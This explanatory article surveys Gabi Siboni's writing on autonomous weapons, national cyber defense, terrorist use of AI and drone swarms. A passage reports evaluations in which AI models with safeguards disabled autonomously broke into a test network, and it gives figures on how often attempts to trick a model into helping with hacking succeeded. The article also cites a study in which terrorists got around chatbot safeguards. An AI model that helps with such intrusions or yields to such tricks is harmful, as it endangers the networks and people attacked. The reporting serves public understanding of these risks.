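# Gabi Siboni on artificial intelligence in military and cyber defense

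## Who is Gabi Siboni, and what has he written about AI and cyber defense?

Gabi Siboni (born 1957) is an Israeli defense researcher, a colonel in the reserves of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and chief executive of the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), a think tank. He writes mostly about military strategy and defending computer networks. A smaller group of papers on artificial intelligence in war covers how much autonomy a weapon may have, what drones can do once they coordinate, and what terrorist groups gain from the same technology. His main works on these subjects date from 2014 to 2026. He wrote all of them with at least one co-author, so they express the co-authors' views as much as his.

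### Career and institutions

Siboni came to the subject as an engineer and an infantry officer. According to JISS's profile, *Colonel (res.) Prof. Gabi Siboni*, he holds two engineering degrees from Tel Aviv University and a doctorate from Ben-Gurion University in geographic information systems, software that stores and analyzes data by location. He served in the Golani infantry brigade and commanded its reconnaissance unit. As a reservist, he was chief of staff of a division in the 2006 Lebanon war.

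From 2006 to 2020 he worked at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv. The INSS staff page, *Gabi Siboni*, lists his titles as senior research fellow and head of two programs, one on military and strategic affairs and one on cyber security. He founded academic journals there on both subjects. He also edited *Military and Strategic Affairs*, later renamed *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*, and published many of his own articles on cyber defense in it.

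INSS, which has ties to Tel Aviv University, opened in 2006 by absorbing an older research center, the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. It aims to do basic research on the security of Israel and the Middle East to high academic standards, and to contribute to public debate and the work of government, according to the statement of purpose at the front of Liran Antebi's Hebrew memorandum *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2020). The statement lists decision makers and the security establishment first among its intended readers. The opinions in INSS publications are their authors' own.

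JISS puts less emphasis on academic standards and more on policy. It calls itself a policy-oriented think tank working "for a Safe Israel", and a family donation funds its policy papers. Those papers normally end with recommendations to the Israeli government, and some take positions on the most disputed questions in Israeli politics. JISS's *Articles Archive* for Siboni includes one article supporting the emigration of Gaza's population and another supporting temporary military rule there. JISS papers, including the technical ones, are therefore likely to contain advocacy.

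### The main works, 2014 to 2026

- January 2014: Siboni and Eshpar (2014), in *Dilemmas in the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, asked how Israel, which already builds and uses weapons with autonomous functions, should prepare for the moral and legal objections to them.
- March 2016: Siboni and Ofer Assaf, in the INSS memorandum *Guidelines for a National Cyber Strategy*, asked what a state has to decide before it can defend its cyberspace, starting with how far it should protect private companies.
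- October 2019: Eisenkot and Siboni (2019), in *Guidelines for Israel's National Security Strategy*, asked which principles should guide Israeli security as a whole. Gadi Eisenkot is a former IDF chief of staff.
- 2023: Charles Freilich, Matthew Cohen and Siboni, in the book *Israel and the Cyber Threat*, asked how a small country became a global cyber power.
- October 2025: Siboni and the terrorism researcher Simon Tsipis asked how terrorist and guerrilla organizations use AI and cyber tools, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations*.
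- July 24, 2026: Siboni and Erez Winner, a reserve brigadier general and former aide to the chief of staff, asked how far Israel can cut its dependence on foreign weapons, in *Israel's Path to Armaments Independence*.
- Summer 2026: Siboni and Winner asked what cheap drones, swarms and AI are doing to war, and how people can keep control of it, in *The Future Battlefield Is Here*. The paper carries no date. Its authors consulted one of their sources on July 26, 2026, so it came out on that day or later.

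The earliest and latest works on this list are about AI in weapons, and those in between are about cyber defense. In 2014 Siboni and Eshpar expected weapons to become more autonomous "in the coming decades". Twelve years later Siboni described the future battlefield in the present tense, and he and Winner cited the 2014 article to support one of their central claims, that autonomy has no single threshold.

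AI is nonetheless a small part of what he publishes. The JISS archive lists 113 English items under his name, of which 86 are articles and the rest are recordings and press appearances. Most of the articles concern Gaza, Lebanon, Iran, Turkey and the organization of the IDF, and only one of the archive's short summaries mentions artificial intelligence. He has also criticized a growing focus on technology, which he blamed in an article on reforming the army for deepening social divisions in the IDF and wearing down its fighting ethos.

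### The 2019 security strategy

The strategy that Siboni wrote with Eisenkot is the broadest of these works, and his later papers on drones and arms production build on its assumptions. They published it with the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, later in the year Eisenkot stepped down as chief of staff. They hoped to start a debate that would lead Israel to adopt an official strategy.

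David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, laid down the country's original security principles. He planned for a coalition of Arab states attacking with large ground armies. Eisenkot and Siboni argue that his principles still hold but that the enemy has changed. In their account, Israel now faces Iran, which seeks regional dominance and a nuclear capability, and armed organizations that make limited attacks and incursions. These adversaries combine physical attacks with steady pressure on Israeli society and on Israel's standing abroad, which Eisenkot and Siboni call a cognitive effort.

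Eisenkot and Siboni sort the external threats into four kinds:

- conventional threats, from armies or from organizations that fight like armies;
- nonconventional threats, which mainly means attempts to acquire nuclear weapons;
- subconventional threats, meaning guerrilla warfare and terrorism;
- threats in cyberspace and in the field of information.

Cyberspace therefore gets its own category. AI does not appear in the abstract, which suggests that it became a main focus of his work only recently.

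Their response starts from the Zionist leader Zeev Jabotinsky's 1923 idea of the "iron wall", which holds that Israel's enemies will make peace only when they conclude that force will not succeed. Eisenkot and Siboni derive from it a strategy that is defensive overall and aims for long periods of quiet. If war comes, the IDF should move the fighting onto enemy territory and end it quickly, because most of Israel's people and infrastructure are on a narrow coastal strip within range of missiles. Between wars, it should initiate offensive operations based on good intelligence. They also advise Israel to assume that its deterrence and peace treaties could collapse, and to keep wide margins of safety.

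Two of their principles, quality over quantity and self-reliance, recur in the later papers on technology. In their view, Israel's forces have to be better than its enemies' because Israel starts at a disadvantage. Self-reliance means that Israel can defend its vital interests without foreign troops or foreign consent.

By 2026 Siboni's views on both had changed somewhat. He and Winner now want large numbers of cheap unmanned systems as well as advanced ones. His position on self-reliance changed more. In 2019 he and Eisenkot counted American military aid among the cornerstones of Israeli security. After the United States held back some arms shipments during the war that began with Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, Siboni and Winner proposed phasing out the aid over ten years.

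### Autonomy and decision support

Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out some or all of a task without a human operating it. Siboni and Winner describe it as a continuum of capabilities that a weapon can have at different levels, and for some functions but not others.

Siboni and Winner point out that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A treaty banning these weapons would have to draw a line somewhere on a scale of increasing autonomy. For example, a pilot steers the simplest kind of small attack drone over a video link all the way to the target. An improved version holds its course by itself when the enemy jams the link. A later one also searches an area and picks out vehicles, while the pilot chooses which of them to hit. Each change makes the drone more autonomous, but no single change turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one.

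The other distinction is between systems that support decisions and systems that make them. Decision-support software analyzes information and makes recommendations, but a human decides. For example, a program might search hours of aerial footage and mark one building as a probable rocket store, and an officer would then look at the evidence and order or refuse a strike. A decision-making system acts on its own conclusion. For example, an air-defense gun might detect an approaching drone, classify it as hostile and fire without anyone approving the shot.

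A machine's autonomy is how much of the work it does alone. This is easily confused with whether the machine decides to act or only supports the person who does. The program that searches the footage may do the whole analysis without an operator and still leave the choice to the officer. A drone may fly itself for an hour but be unable to release a weapon until someone gives the order.

The distinction can also be unclear in practice. An officer may formally decide whether to approve a target, but have only a few seconds to do so and no way to check why the software picked it. Siboni and Winner think such approval is worth little, and much of what they say about human control follows from this view.

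### What kind of evidence he offers

All of these works advocate or discuss policy. In *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, the one most directly concerned with AI, Siboni and Winner draw on published accounts of the war in Ukraine and the fighting in the Middle East to argue what Israel should build and which rules it should set. They report no experiments, weapons tests or data of their own.

Siboni and Winner cite twenty works in the paper. Six are news reports, six come from American research institutes and advocacy groups, and four come from international bodies (the United Nations, the Red Cross and NATO's parliamentary assembly). Three are earlier papers by Siboni or a JISS colleague, and only one is an article from an outside academic journal. Some of the sourcing is thin. For example, they rely on a Ukrainian news site's summary of a Wall Street Journal story for Ukraine's progress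 with swarms.

Open sources of this kind can show that a weapon exists and that an army has used it. They are much less reliable about how well it works, since armies and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate and failures tend to stay secret. Researchers could test other claims in the paper. For instance, Siboni and Winner write that operators tend to accept a machine's recommendation because it seems faster and more objective than their own judgment. That is plausible, and experiments could show how often it happens and under what conditions, but the paper gives no figures.

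JISS describes Siboni as a senior consultant to the IDF, other Israeli security organizations and the security industry. His consulting firm, G. Bina, has sold cybersecurity advice to Israeli infrastructure and defense companies. This experience is a reason to take him seriously on what armies want and how they buy it, and he may well know more than he publishes. But it doesn't help readers check a particular claim, because he doesn't cite what he learned from clients.

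Siboni's consulting for the defense industry also gives him an interest in what he recommends. He wants Israel to develop its own swarms and greatly expand its domestic arms production, and firms in the industry he advises would get the contracts. JISS discloses the consulting in its note on the author but doesn't name any clients. Nothing in the papers suggests that a client shaped a recommendation, and some of his proposals would cost the industry money. For example, he and Winner want legal review, reliability testing and full documentation of data sources for any system that influences the choice of targets.

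### Control of weapons and control of AI

Siboni writes about how armies and their enemies use AI. AI safety researchers often use the phrase "loss of control" for a different danger, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. None of the summaries in JISS's archive of his English articles, which extends to late 2026, deals with that danger. The archive leaves out his work in Hebrew and his years at INSS, so we can say only that the subject is absent from the summaries of his recent English work.

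The loss of control Siboni does write about happens inside an army. He and Winner describe commanders who adopt AI to cope with too much information, then shorten the time for review, then let the system use force against certain kinds of target. Each step has a sensible reason, but by the end the software is making the decisions, even though a person is still at the console.

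## How would he defend a country's networks, and what does he think AI gives terrorists?

Siboni set out his main plan for defending a country's computers in *Guidelines for a National Cyber Strategy*, a 2016 memorandum he wrote with Ofer Assaf. Siboni and Assaf assume that a determined attacker will get in sooner or later. This assumption matters more now than it did in 2016 because AI models can break into some networks without human help. In his 2025 paper with Simon Tsipis, Siboni examined what AI does for terrorist organizations.

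### Keeping the country running

The main goal of the defense is to keep the state operating while under attack, which Siboni and Assaf call functional continuity. By this standard, a hospital network that attackers enter often but that recovers within an hour is better defended than one they enter once and shut down for a week. Their second goal is for Israel's leaders to be able to order operations against an enemy, online or with conventional weapons, confident that the country can absorb a cyberattack in return.

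They divide attacks into three types:

- An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a hidden, long-lasting intrusion deep into an organization's computer system.
- A rapid, superficial attack has results that everyone can see at once. The attackers deface a website, or flood it with traffic so that nobody can reach it.
- A hardware attack works through the physical components. For example, someone might tamper with a chip before the buyer installs it.

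The second type is the easiest to deal with. Siboni and Assaf want internet providers to supply enough spare bandwidth to absorb a flood of traffic, and they want temporary sites ready to replace those under attack. Hardware attacks are hard even to identify, so they propose a national laboratory capability to look for them, and locally made hardware where security needs are exceptional. Most of their other defensive proposals target APTs.

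The attackers they have in mind include hostile states, terrorist organizations, private individuals and hacktivists, who attack computers for a political cause. They write that the "line of defense is bound to be breached" by a determined attacker, however sophisticated it is. Israel therefore has to prepare for recovery as seriously as for prevention.

### From early warning to recovery

Security engineers often describe an intrusion as a chain of seven stages, following a model that the American arms company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The attacker studies the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, exploits a flaw to run it, sets up lasting access, opens a channel to control it from outside, and finally pursues their goal, such as copying files. Blocking any one stage can stop the attack. The steps of Siboni and Assaf's defense (early warning, prevention, detection, reaction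 and recovery) apply at different points in this chain.

Early warning covers the first two stages, which happen largely outside the defender's network. Siboni and Assaf call for continuous intelligence collection on Israel's enemies and for a national computer emergency response team that keeps an up-to-date picture of the country's networks. They also want organizations to tell one another about attacks, so that later targets can learn from earlier ones. Prevention is meant to stop the malicious code from arriving and running. It includes deterrence, for which they want a plan for striking back.

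Detection becomes critical once the attacker has a foothold. An APT may then continue for months, which gives the defenders time to find it. To react to attacks, Siboni and Assaf propose rapid response teams that study particular groups of attackers and their tools. They also regard a national capability for recovery, the last stage, as critical.

When defenders discover someone stealing data, Siboni and Assaf would rather contain the thief and study the attack before cutting the connection. This makes sense because a careful intruder usually has several ways in, and closing one reveals that the defenders are watching. If they wait, they can learn which machines the intruder controls and what the intruder wants, and they can describe the tools to other likely targets. The drawback is that some data may leak in the meantime.

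Waiting to remove an intruder is much harder to justify when the intruder could stop an essential service or is about to steal something vital to the country. If someone has reached the controls of a water plant, the defenders have to remove them at once, even if they could have learned more by waiting.

### Known attacks and unusual behavior

To detect APTs, Siboni and Assaf want to combine tools that rely on knowledge of earlier attacks with tools that don't. The first kind looks for signatures, such as a piece of code from a previous intrusion. These tools raise few false alarms but miss new attacks, which are getting easier to produce. In September 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws on its own during testing. Signatures can't cover a flaw that nobody knew about, but they may still detect an intruder who exploits it and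 later uses a familiar tool.

The alternative is to learn how a network normally behaves and flag departures from it, such as an accounts clerk's computer copying engineering drawings at three in the morning. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but people often do unusual things for innocent reasons.

An example with invented numbers shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of which belong to an intruder, and a detector flags 90% of the intruder's events and 1% of the innocent ones. It would produce nine real alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, each day's alarms would keep more than 200 people busy for a full shift.

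If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, which three analysts could handle. Lowering the rate that far usually means making the detector less sensitive. Defenders can accept a large loss of sensitivity because they only have to notice the intruder once. If each of the intruder's ten events had an independent 30% chance of being flagged, the detector would still catch at least one of them about 97% of the time. But the chances often aren't independent. An intruder who uses a stolen password and works during office hours may look normal every time.

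Siboni and Assaf are right to want both methods, but the usefulness of behavior-based detection depends on how often it raises false alarms. It probably works best on machines with a predictable routine, such as the controllers in a power station, where almost any change is worth checking.

### Who would be responsible

Siboni and Assaf would leave the security organizations in charge of defending the security sector. Law enforcement, headed by the police, would handle attacks on civilians. A National Cyber Defense Authority, which Israel was then setting up, would make everyone cooperate and would check that civilian bodies follow the rules.

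This division would be hard to apply because defenders seldom know at the start who has broken in. An intrusion at a private hospital could come from a criminal after money or from a foreign intelligence service, which the police are badly placed to deal with. The division's success would depend heavily on how quickly the authority could move a case from one body to another.

Siboni and Assaf propose a compulsory cyber resilience report for businesses. A company would have to identify its weak points and explain how it will protect them, first when it seeks planning approval and later under the business licensing law. One advantage is that Israel could use procedures it already has. Two years later, Siboni and Hadas Klein developed the management side of this proposal in *Guidelines for the Management of Cyber Risks* (2018). By then, regulators in several sectors required organizations to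 manage cyber risks.

Siboni and Assaf advise Israel to make cyberattacks part of its wider military plans and to involve its own attackers in planning the defense.

Siboni's next general model gave recovery less prominence. Cohen, Freilich and Siboni (2017), in *Four Big "Ds" and a Little "r"*, argued that cyber threats are not fundamentally different from other threats in which a weaker side avoids its enemy's strengths. They drew on the classic military principles of detection, deterrence, defense and defeat. Resilience is the "little r" of the title. The three later wrote the 2023 book *Israel and the Cyber Threat*.

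### Israel's 2025–2028 strategy

Israel's National Cyber Directorate published a new national strategy in February 2025. It took account of the war that began in October 2023 and of cyberattacks by Iran and its proxies, according to Tel Aviv University's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy* page. The previous strategy, from 2017, had presented cyberspace largely as a source of economic growth and national strength. *Analysis and Recommendations for Israel’s New National Cyber Strategy* (Shabtai, 2025) explains that the new one concentrates on security. Shay Shabtai is a reserve colonel at the BESA Center, another Israeli think tank, and discloses that he advised the directorate on the new strategy.

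The directorate's current thinking on breaches is much like Siboni and Assaf's. One of its four principles is resilience and crisis management, because it considers crises certain to occur. It also aims for zero significant damage to critical infrastructure. It can expect crises and still meet that aim only if defenders catch intruders before they do much harm, so detection and reaction are the most important parts of the plan. Nothing shows that the directorate took the idea from the memorandum, and Shabtai describes the strategy's contents as standard thinking around the world.

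The two plans differ most on whether to compel businesses to report on their resilience. Siboni and Assaf wanted to require it by law, while the directorate prefers to motivate businesses and proposes a national system for voluntary reporting. Shabtai thinks the voluntary approach is wise because overly strict reporting duties are a poor answer to cyber threats. He also points out that the directorate has little enforcement power outside critical infrastructure, so it has to be useful enough that others want to work with it. He compares its plan with the American strategy of 2023, which relied far more on regulation.

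Siboni and Assaf have some sympathy with the voluntary approach. They praise Israel's informal culture, in which people who know one another help out in an emergency, sometimes better than a legal duty could make them. But this goodwill mostly helps after an attack. It gives a company little reason to spend money on security beforehand, especially when a breach would mainly hurt its customers or the country. The compulsory report looks like a better way to encourage that spending.

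Siboni and Assaf also wanted a prepared plan for retaliation in cyberspace, as a possible deterrent. The directorate refers only vaguely to a "response to attackers". Shabtai wants Israel to settle on a clear policy, even if it does so in private.

### Breaches in the age of AI hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since run something close to a direct test of whether defenses can withstand attack. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which the institute built with a security-reviewed design and no deliberate way in. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the work took experts five months and that the institute expected the network to remain unbroken for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did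 so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test was easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, it would be hard to argue from these results that a well-built network can keep a capable attacker out by design alone.

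 Siboni and Assaf's premise has held up well.

Their picture of the attacker is more outdated. They wrote about a determined enemy, but an attacker hardly needs determination when GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50 in computing. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so defenders who plan to contain an intruder and study the attack would have to do both in an afternoon. They would also have to warn other organizations within hours for the warning to be useful.

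The test doesn't show whether the rest of their defense would work, because nobody was there to detect the intruder or react. An AI agent that does in five hours what might take a person weeks may also behave strangely enough to set off alarms.

Other evidence suggests that well-defended targets can still withstand attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Safeguards also stop many would-be attackers from using these abilities. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, so about one in twelve got through.

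Safeguards matter less for models that anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute estimated that in 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap has since narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest advances as quickly.

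The pace is also a problem for the business resilience report. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would double about five times in the two years after a company filed its report, so businesses would have to update their reports far more often than they renew most licenses.

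Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. Siboni and Assaf had also emphasized resilience ten years earlier.

### What AI gives terrorists

In their October 2025 paper, Siboni and Tsipis argue that AI mainly helps terrorist groups do more of what they already did. Supporters of the Islamic State have used chatbots to turn written propaganda into news bulletins, and groups linked to al-Qaeda have announced online workshops on the technology. Chatbots can hold conversations with many potential recruits at once. AI also makes it easier to raise money through fraud, for example by imitating a voice the victim trusts. Siboni and Tsipis also cover Mexican drug cartels, which they think terrorists might copy.

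They caution that much of terrorists' documented use of AI is experimental and unsophisticated, and that most groups rely on tools available to everyone. For groups in the Middle East, they call the effect so far "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and say AI is not yet relevant to carrying out physical attacks.

Their conclusion makes the much broader claim that the use of AI "spans all core elements of asymmetric warfare", meaning war between a state and a much weaker opponent. Physical attacks are surely a core element of such a war, and by their own account AI hardly figures in them yet. The next sentence says that these groups use AI-generated content primarily for recruitment, propaganda and financing, as well as for spreading fear. This narrower claim is preferable because it fits their evidence.

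The evidence is uneven. Siboni and Tsipis cite United Nations reports and specialist research centers, but at least eight of their 70 footnotes cite posts on the social network X. Most of those links carry a tag from Grok, the chatbot built into X, so they or an assistant probably found the posts by asking it. The problem is that some of the posts don't appear to support the text. For example, they cite a post about Pakistani intelligence learning psychological warfare from the CIA as the source for the claim that groups are using AI to predict public reactions.

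Some of the examples also describe people other than those the claims are about. Siboni and Tsipis say that cartels use facial recognition to find and recruit drivers, but their example is an investigation in which federal agents used it to identify a recruiter. The example comes from Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition technology.

*Exploitation of Generative AI by Terrorist Groups* (Nelu, 2024), one of their better sources, has a similar weakness. It gives specific cases of propaganda, including fake images of Israeli soldiers in diapers, apparently from a Hamas-affiliated group. But its hacking examples are a Russian military intelligence unit and an Iranian group, neither of which is a terrorist organization in the usual sense. The evidence that terrorists use AI for propaganda is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they use it for hacking is weak.

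Siboni and Tsipis's cautious judgment was reasonable in October 2025 but is less secure now. The Decoder mentions a recent study in which terrorist groups got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. If that is right, terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda, though the chatbots may not have improved their plans.

The larger change is in what the tools can do. Siboni and Tsipis identify a lack of technical expertise as one of the main limits on these groups, which have had to recruit specialists or hire hackers. The Zero Energy results suggest that a model without safeguards could do much of the specialists' work. A group that could once only deface a website might then attempt the kind of deep intrusion that most worried Siboni and Assaf. None of the evidence here shows a terrorist group doing this. But "evolutionary" describes what groups did with the chatbots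 of 2023 to 2025, and Israel would be unwise to base its defenses on that description.

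## What does he expect drone swarms and AI to change in war, and what should Israel build?

In their 2026 JISS paper *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, Siboni and Winner argue that cheap unmanned weapons are already transforming combat between armed forces. They expect the advantage to go to whoever can coordinate these weapons in large numbers and adapt fastest. By contrast, in 2025 Siboni and Tsipis saw almost no role for AI in terrorists' physical attacks.

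They identify four trends:

- Small, cheap, expendable drones are a fast-growing threat.
- Small unmanned systems are spreading to land and sea.
- Armies are moving from operating single drones to operating swarms.
- AI is doing more of the work of finding, ranking and attacking targets, which pushes people out of the decision.

They consider the combination of the last two the most dangerous, because of what it does to human control.

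### How a swarm differs from many drones

Siboni and Winner define a swarm as a system of many platforms that share information, divide tasks, exchange roles and adapt as circumstances change. No single platform leads it. If ten pilots fly ten drones separately, two of them may attack the same truck while another escapes. In a swarm, the drones would divide the trucks among themselves and reassign a target when the drone heading for it is lost.

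An example with invented numbers shows how much it can help if surviving drones can take over the roles of lost ones. Suppose an attack needs one drone to find targets, one to relay signals and at least one to strike, and each of ten drones has a 70% chance of surviving. If only one particular drone can find targets and only one other can relay signals, both survive 49% of the time. If any drone can take any role, the attack fails only when fewer than three survive, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The calculation assumes that the drones are lost independently, so a jammer that disables all of them at once would cancel the benefit.

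Siboni and Winner describe four types of swarm. Aerial swarms can saturate air defenses, with some drones spotting targets and others attacking them. In a ground swarm, one robot might scout while others carry ammunition, relay communications or evacuate the wounded. Naval swarms, on or below the surface, can threaten warships, ports, cables and pipelines. The fourth type, which Siboni and Winner consider the hardest to stop, combines the other three under one networked command. For example, drones might keep a port's air defenses busy while unmanned boats approach the piers.

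### The cost of shooting down cheap drones

Siboni and Winner say a drone costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and argue that a defender can't always respond with costly missiles. They give no price for an interceptor, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones at $2,000 each, and the defender fires one $50,000 missile at each. The attack costs $200,000 and the defense costs $5 million, or 25 times as much. Suppose instead that jammers and guns engage the drones first, at $500 per drone, and stop 80 of them. The defense then costs $1.05 million, which is still about five times the cost of the attack. The jammers and guns would have to stop 97 of the 100 drones for the two sides to spend the same amount.

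The ratio overstates the problem in one respect, since a $50,000 missile is well worth its price if it saves a power station. The size of the stockpile is probably a more serious limit. If the attacker sends 100 drones every night for a month, the defender needs 3,000 missiles.

This is why Siboni and Winner want Israel to attack the swarm as a system. Defenders would identify launch sites, communications relays and how the drones divide roles, then jam or destroy whatever keeps the drones coordinated. Israel would also strike the factories, warehouses, ground stations and motherships that support the swarm, because one strike on a warehouse could destroy more drones than a night of interceptions.

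However, disrupting the network works only if the drones depend on it. Siboni and Winner report that jamming is pushing drones toward optical navigation and autonomous flight, and they describe a fully distributed swarm that hunts like a pack of wolves, which would leave much less to jam. Striking factories avoids that problem but requires good intelligence and a willingness to widen the war, and small workshops are easy to move. Israel would therefore still rely heavily on local defenses, which Siboni and Winner want the strikes to complement.

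### What Ukraine shows

Most of Siboni and Winner's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and it supports the first two trends better than the third. Their strongest case is the Black Sea, where unmanned boats became effective enough to force the Russian fleet out of some areas. They call this a glimpse of a future with maritime swarms, but it is evidence of what cheap boats can do rather than evidence that swarms work.

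On swarms, they report that some Ukrainian programs let drones and ground systems take part in coordinated operations with fewer operators. They caution that a gap remains between Ukraine's ambitions for AI-enabled warfare and "broad, mature operational capability".

Both statements may be out of date. The sources for Ukraine's swarms are from September 2025, and the caveat rests on a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. That report was 16 months old when the paper came out and is 21 months old now, a long time in a war that the paper describes as advancing through thousands of small experiments. Ukraine may have closed much of the gap since then, or Russian jamming may have kept it open, and the paper's evidence doesn't show which.

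How soon swarms will be ready affects what Israel should buy first. If they are nearly ready, it makes sense to design the army's communications around them now. If they aren't, Israel would gain more in the next few years from large numbers of ordinary drones and cheap defenses against them.

### What Israel should build, and what it has built

Siboni and Winner want Israel to have its own swarms in the air, on land and at sea, partly because they think an army that can't operate swarms will struggle to understand how to stop them. Aerial swarms would locate missile launchers and pursue enemy cells even where GPS doesn't work. Ground robots would go ahead of soldiers to clear routes and search tunnels. Unmanned vessels would protect ports and offshore platforms, and could block shipping routes.

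They would give every battalion and brigade combat team its own drones, ground robots and sensors, so that robots are no longer limited to specialist units. This proposal builds on the plans of Eyal Zamir, the IDF chief of staff, who has said the next multi-year program will integrate robots into combat teams. They would also give each base, port, power station and moving force a local defense package with short-range detection, jamming, accurate light weapons, cheap interceptors and physical protection.

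Two of their organizational proposals are harder to combine. They want frontline units to help develop swarms by using early versions and improving them quickly. They also want one operational body to set a common architecture for communications, cybersecurity and telling friend from foe, and they don't want individual corps developing swarms in isolation. If that body has to approve every new drone, it could easily become a slow procurement system like the one they want to escape. It would do less harm if it standardized only what all systems must share, such as message formats, and left the rest to the units.

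The Defense Ministry was already working on parts of this before the paper appeared. In December 2024 it set up an AI and Autonomy Directorate, which has about 100 employees and works with dozens of startups, according to a Jerusalem Post interview with its head, Yaron Sherig. Soldiers, some directly from the field, come to its offices to comment on products. Sherig also wants a shared communication protocol so that equipment from different manufacturers can work together across the air force, navy and ground forces. This is close to the common architecture that Siboni and Winner want, but Sherig described it as a goal the directorate has not yet reached.

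The IDF created its new AI Division after the failures of October 7, inside the directorate that runs its communications and computing, The Jerusalem Post reported. The division's reserve unit, AIDF, is meant to bring in experts from the technology industry, with about 100 posts in the first phase. One project, Osnat, builds scenarios for training exercises. Another, still at an early stage, helps the army find suppliers and check prices. The division also hopes to turn large amounts of video into text, so that software could detect when many people report distress at once, as they did online on October 7.

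These projects handle information and support decisions. None of them is a swarm, and neither organization is the joint operational body that Siboni and Winner propose.

### Independence in weapons

An army that relies on large numbers of expendable weapons has to be able to replace them. In their July 2026 JISS paper on armaments independence, Siboni and Winner argue that Israel can't count on allies for replacements. France imposed an arms embargo on the eve of the 1967 war, and in 2024 the Biden administration delayed guidance kits for heavy bombs and stopped shipments of armored bulldozers. In 2025, Germany partially suspended arms exports to Israel, and Spain and Slovenia imposed full embargoes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *European Arms Embargoes Push Israel Toward Domestic Defense Manufacturing*.

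Siboni and Winner themselves say, however, that American delays were only one cause of the wartime shortage. The IDF had stocked too little for a long war. It had also expected to draw on American stores in Israel, which were largely empty because the United States had sent their contents to Ukraine. Bigger stockpiles would help with all these problems, and Israel could probably build them sooner than it could replace its foreign suppliers.

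Siboni and Winner want Israel to produce more domestically, use a wider range of suppliers, produce jointly with countries such as India and South Korea, and phase out American military aid over ten years. They don't want it to make everything itself. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser who is also at JISS, said in JNS's *Israel moves to bolster self-sufficiency amid wave of arms embargoes* that Israel will never produce anything like F-35 fighters or submarines.

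The cuts in Siboni and Winner's plan are too small to end the aid on their timetable. They propose reducing the annual $3.8 billion by 10 to 15 percent every two years. Five such cuts in ten years would remove 50 to 75 percent of the original amount, leaving about $1 billion to $1.9 billion a year. To reach zero in that time, each cut would have to be 20 percent.

They also suggest multinational consortia for aircraft and armored vehicles, and in the swarm paper they add autonomous systems. The partners would share costs, but any partner that makes an essential part could withhold it. They recognize this danger when they write that diversification "merely spreads the risk". Cheap drones look like better candidates for domestic production than fighter aircraft, but Israel would still need a secure supply of motors, batteries and chips, and they say little in either paper about where these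 would come from.

Much of the plan is already government policy. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said that Israel should phase out American aid within a decade. Alma Research and Education Center's *Blue-and-White Arms* describes expanded production of Iron Dome and Arrow interceptors, joint production in India, and talks with Washington that began in June 2026 on an agreement emphasizing joint weapons production. Amir Baram, the director general of Israel's Ministry of Defense, has called for an alliance stretching from India through the United Arab Emirates to Greece and Cyprus, according to the ministry's *Israel Must Prepare for a New Regional Architecture as Iran Threat Grows* (2026).

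Money is reaching newer companies more slowly. In August 2026 Baram met the heads of about 20 defense-technology firms. The Israel Ministry of Defense's announcement of the meeting, *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026), reports about $330 million in ministry orders, apparently to firms of this kind, double the figure for the same period in 2025. Earlier in the year, Baram said in the ministry's *Over $3B in Domestic Procurement Since Start of 2026* (2026) that it had already placed over $3 billion in domestic orders. Established manufacturers therefore probably still get most of the money.

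### Spyware exports

Siboni and Winner expect exports and new skilled jobs to offset much of the cost of independence, so Israel's reputation as an exporter matters to their plan. Siboni has nevertheless defended NSO Group, one of the companies that damaged that reputation most. NSO sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone without the owner's knowledge. In July 2021 the journalism nonprofit Forbidden Stories reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists, politicians and critics.

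Siboni called the affair "an orchestrated effort to harm Israel" in JNS's *Criticism of NSO likely part of ‘orchestrated effort to harm Israel’*, published that August. He pointed out that companies in France, the United States and Britain sell similar services without facing such attacks. He said that Israel has a very strict export law and that NSO would never export without approval from a committee of several ministries.

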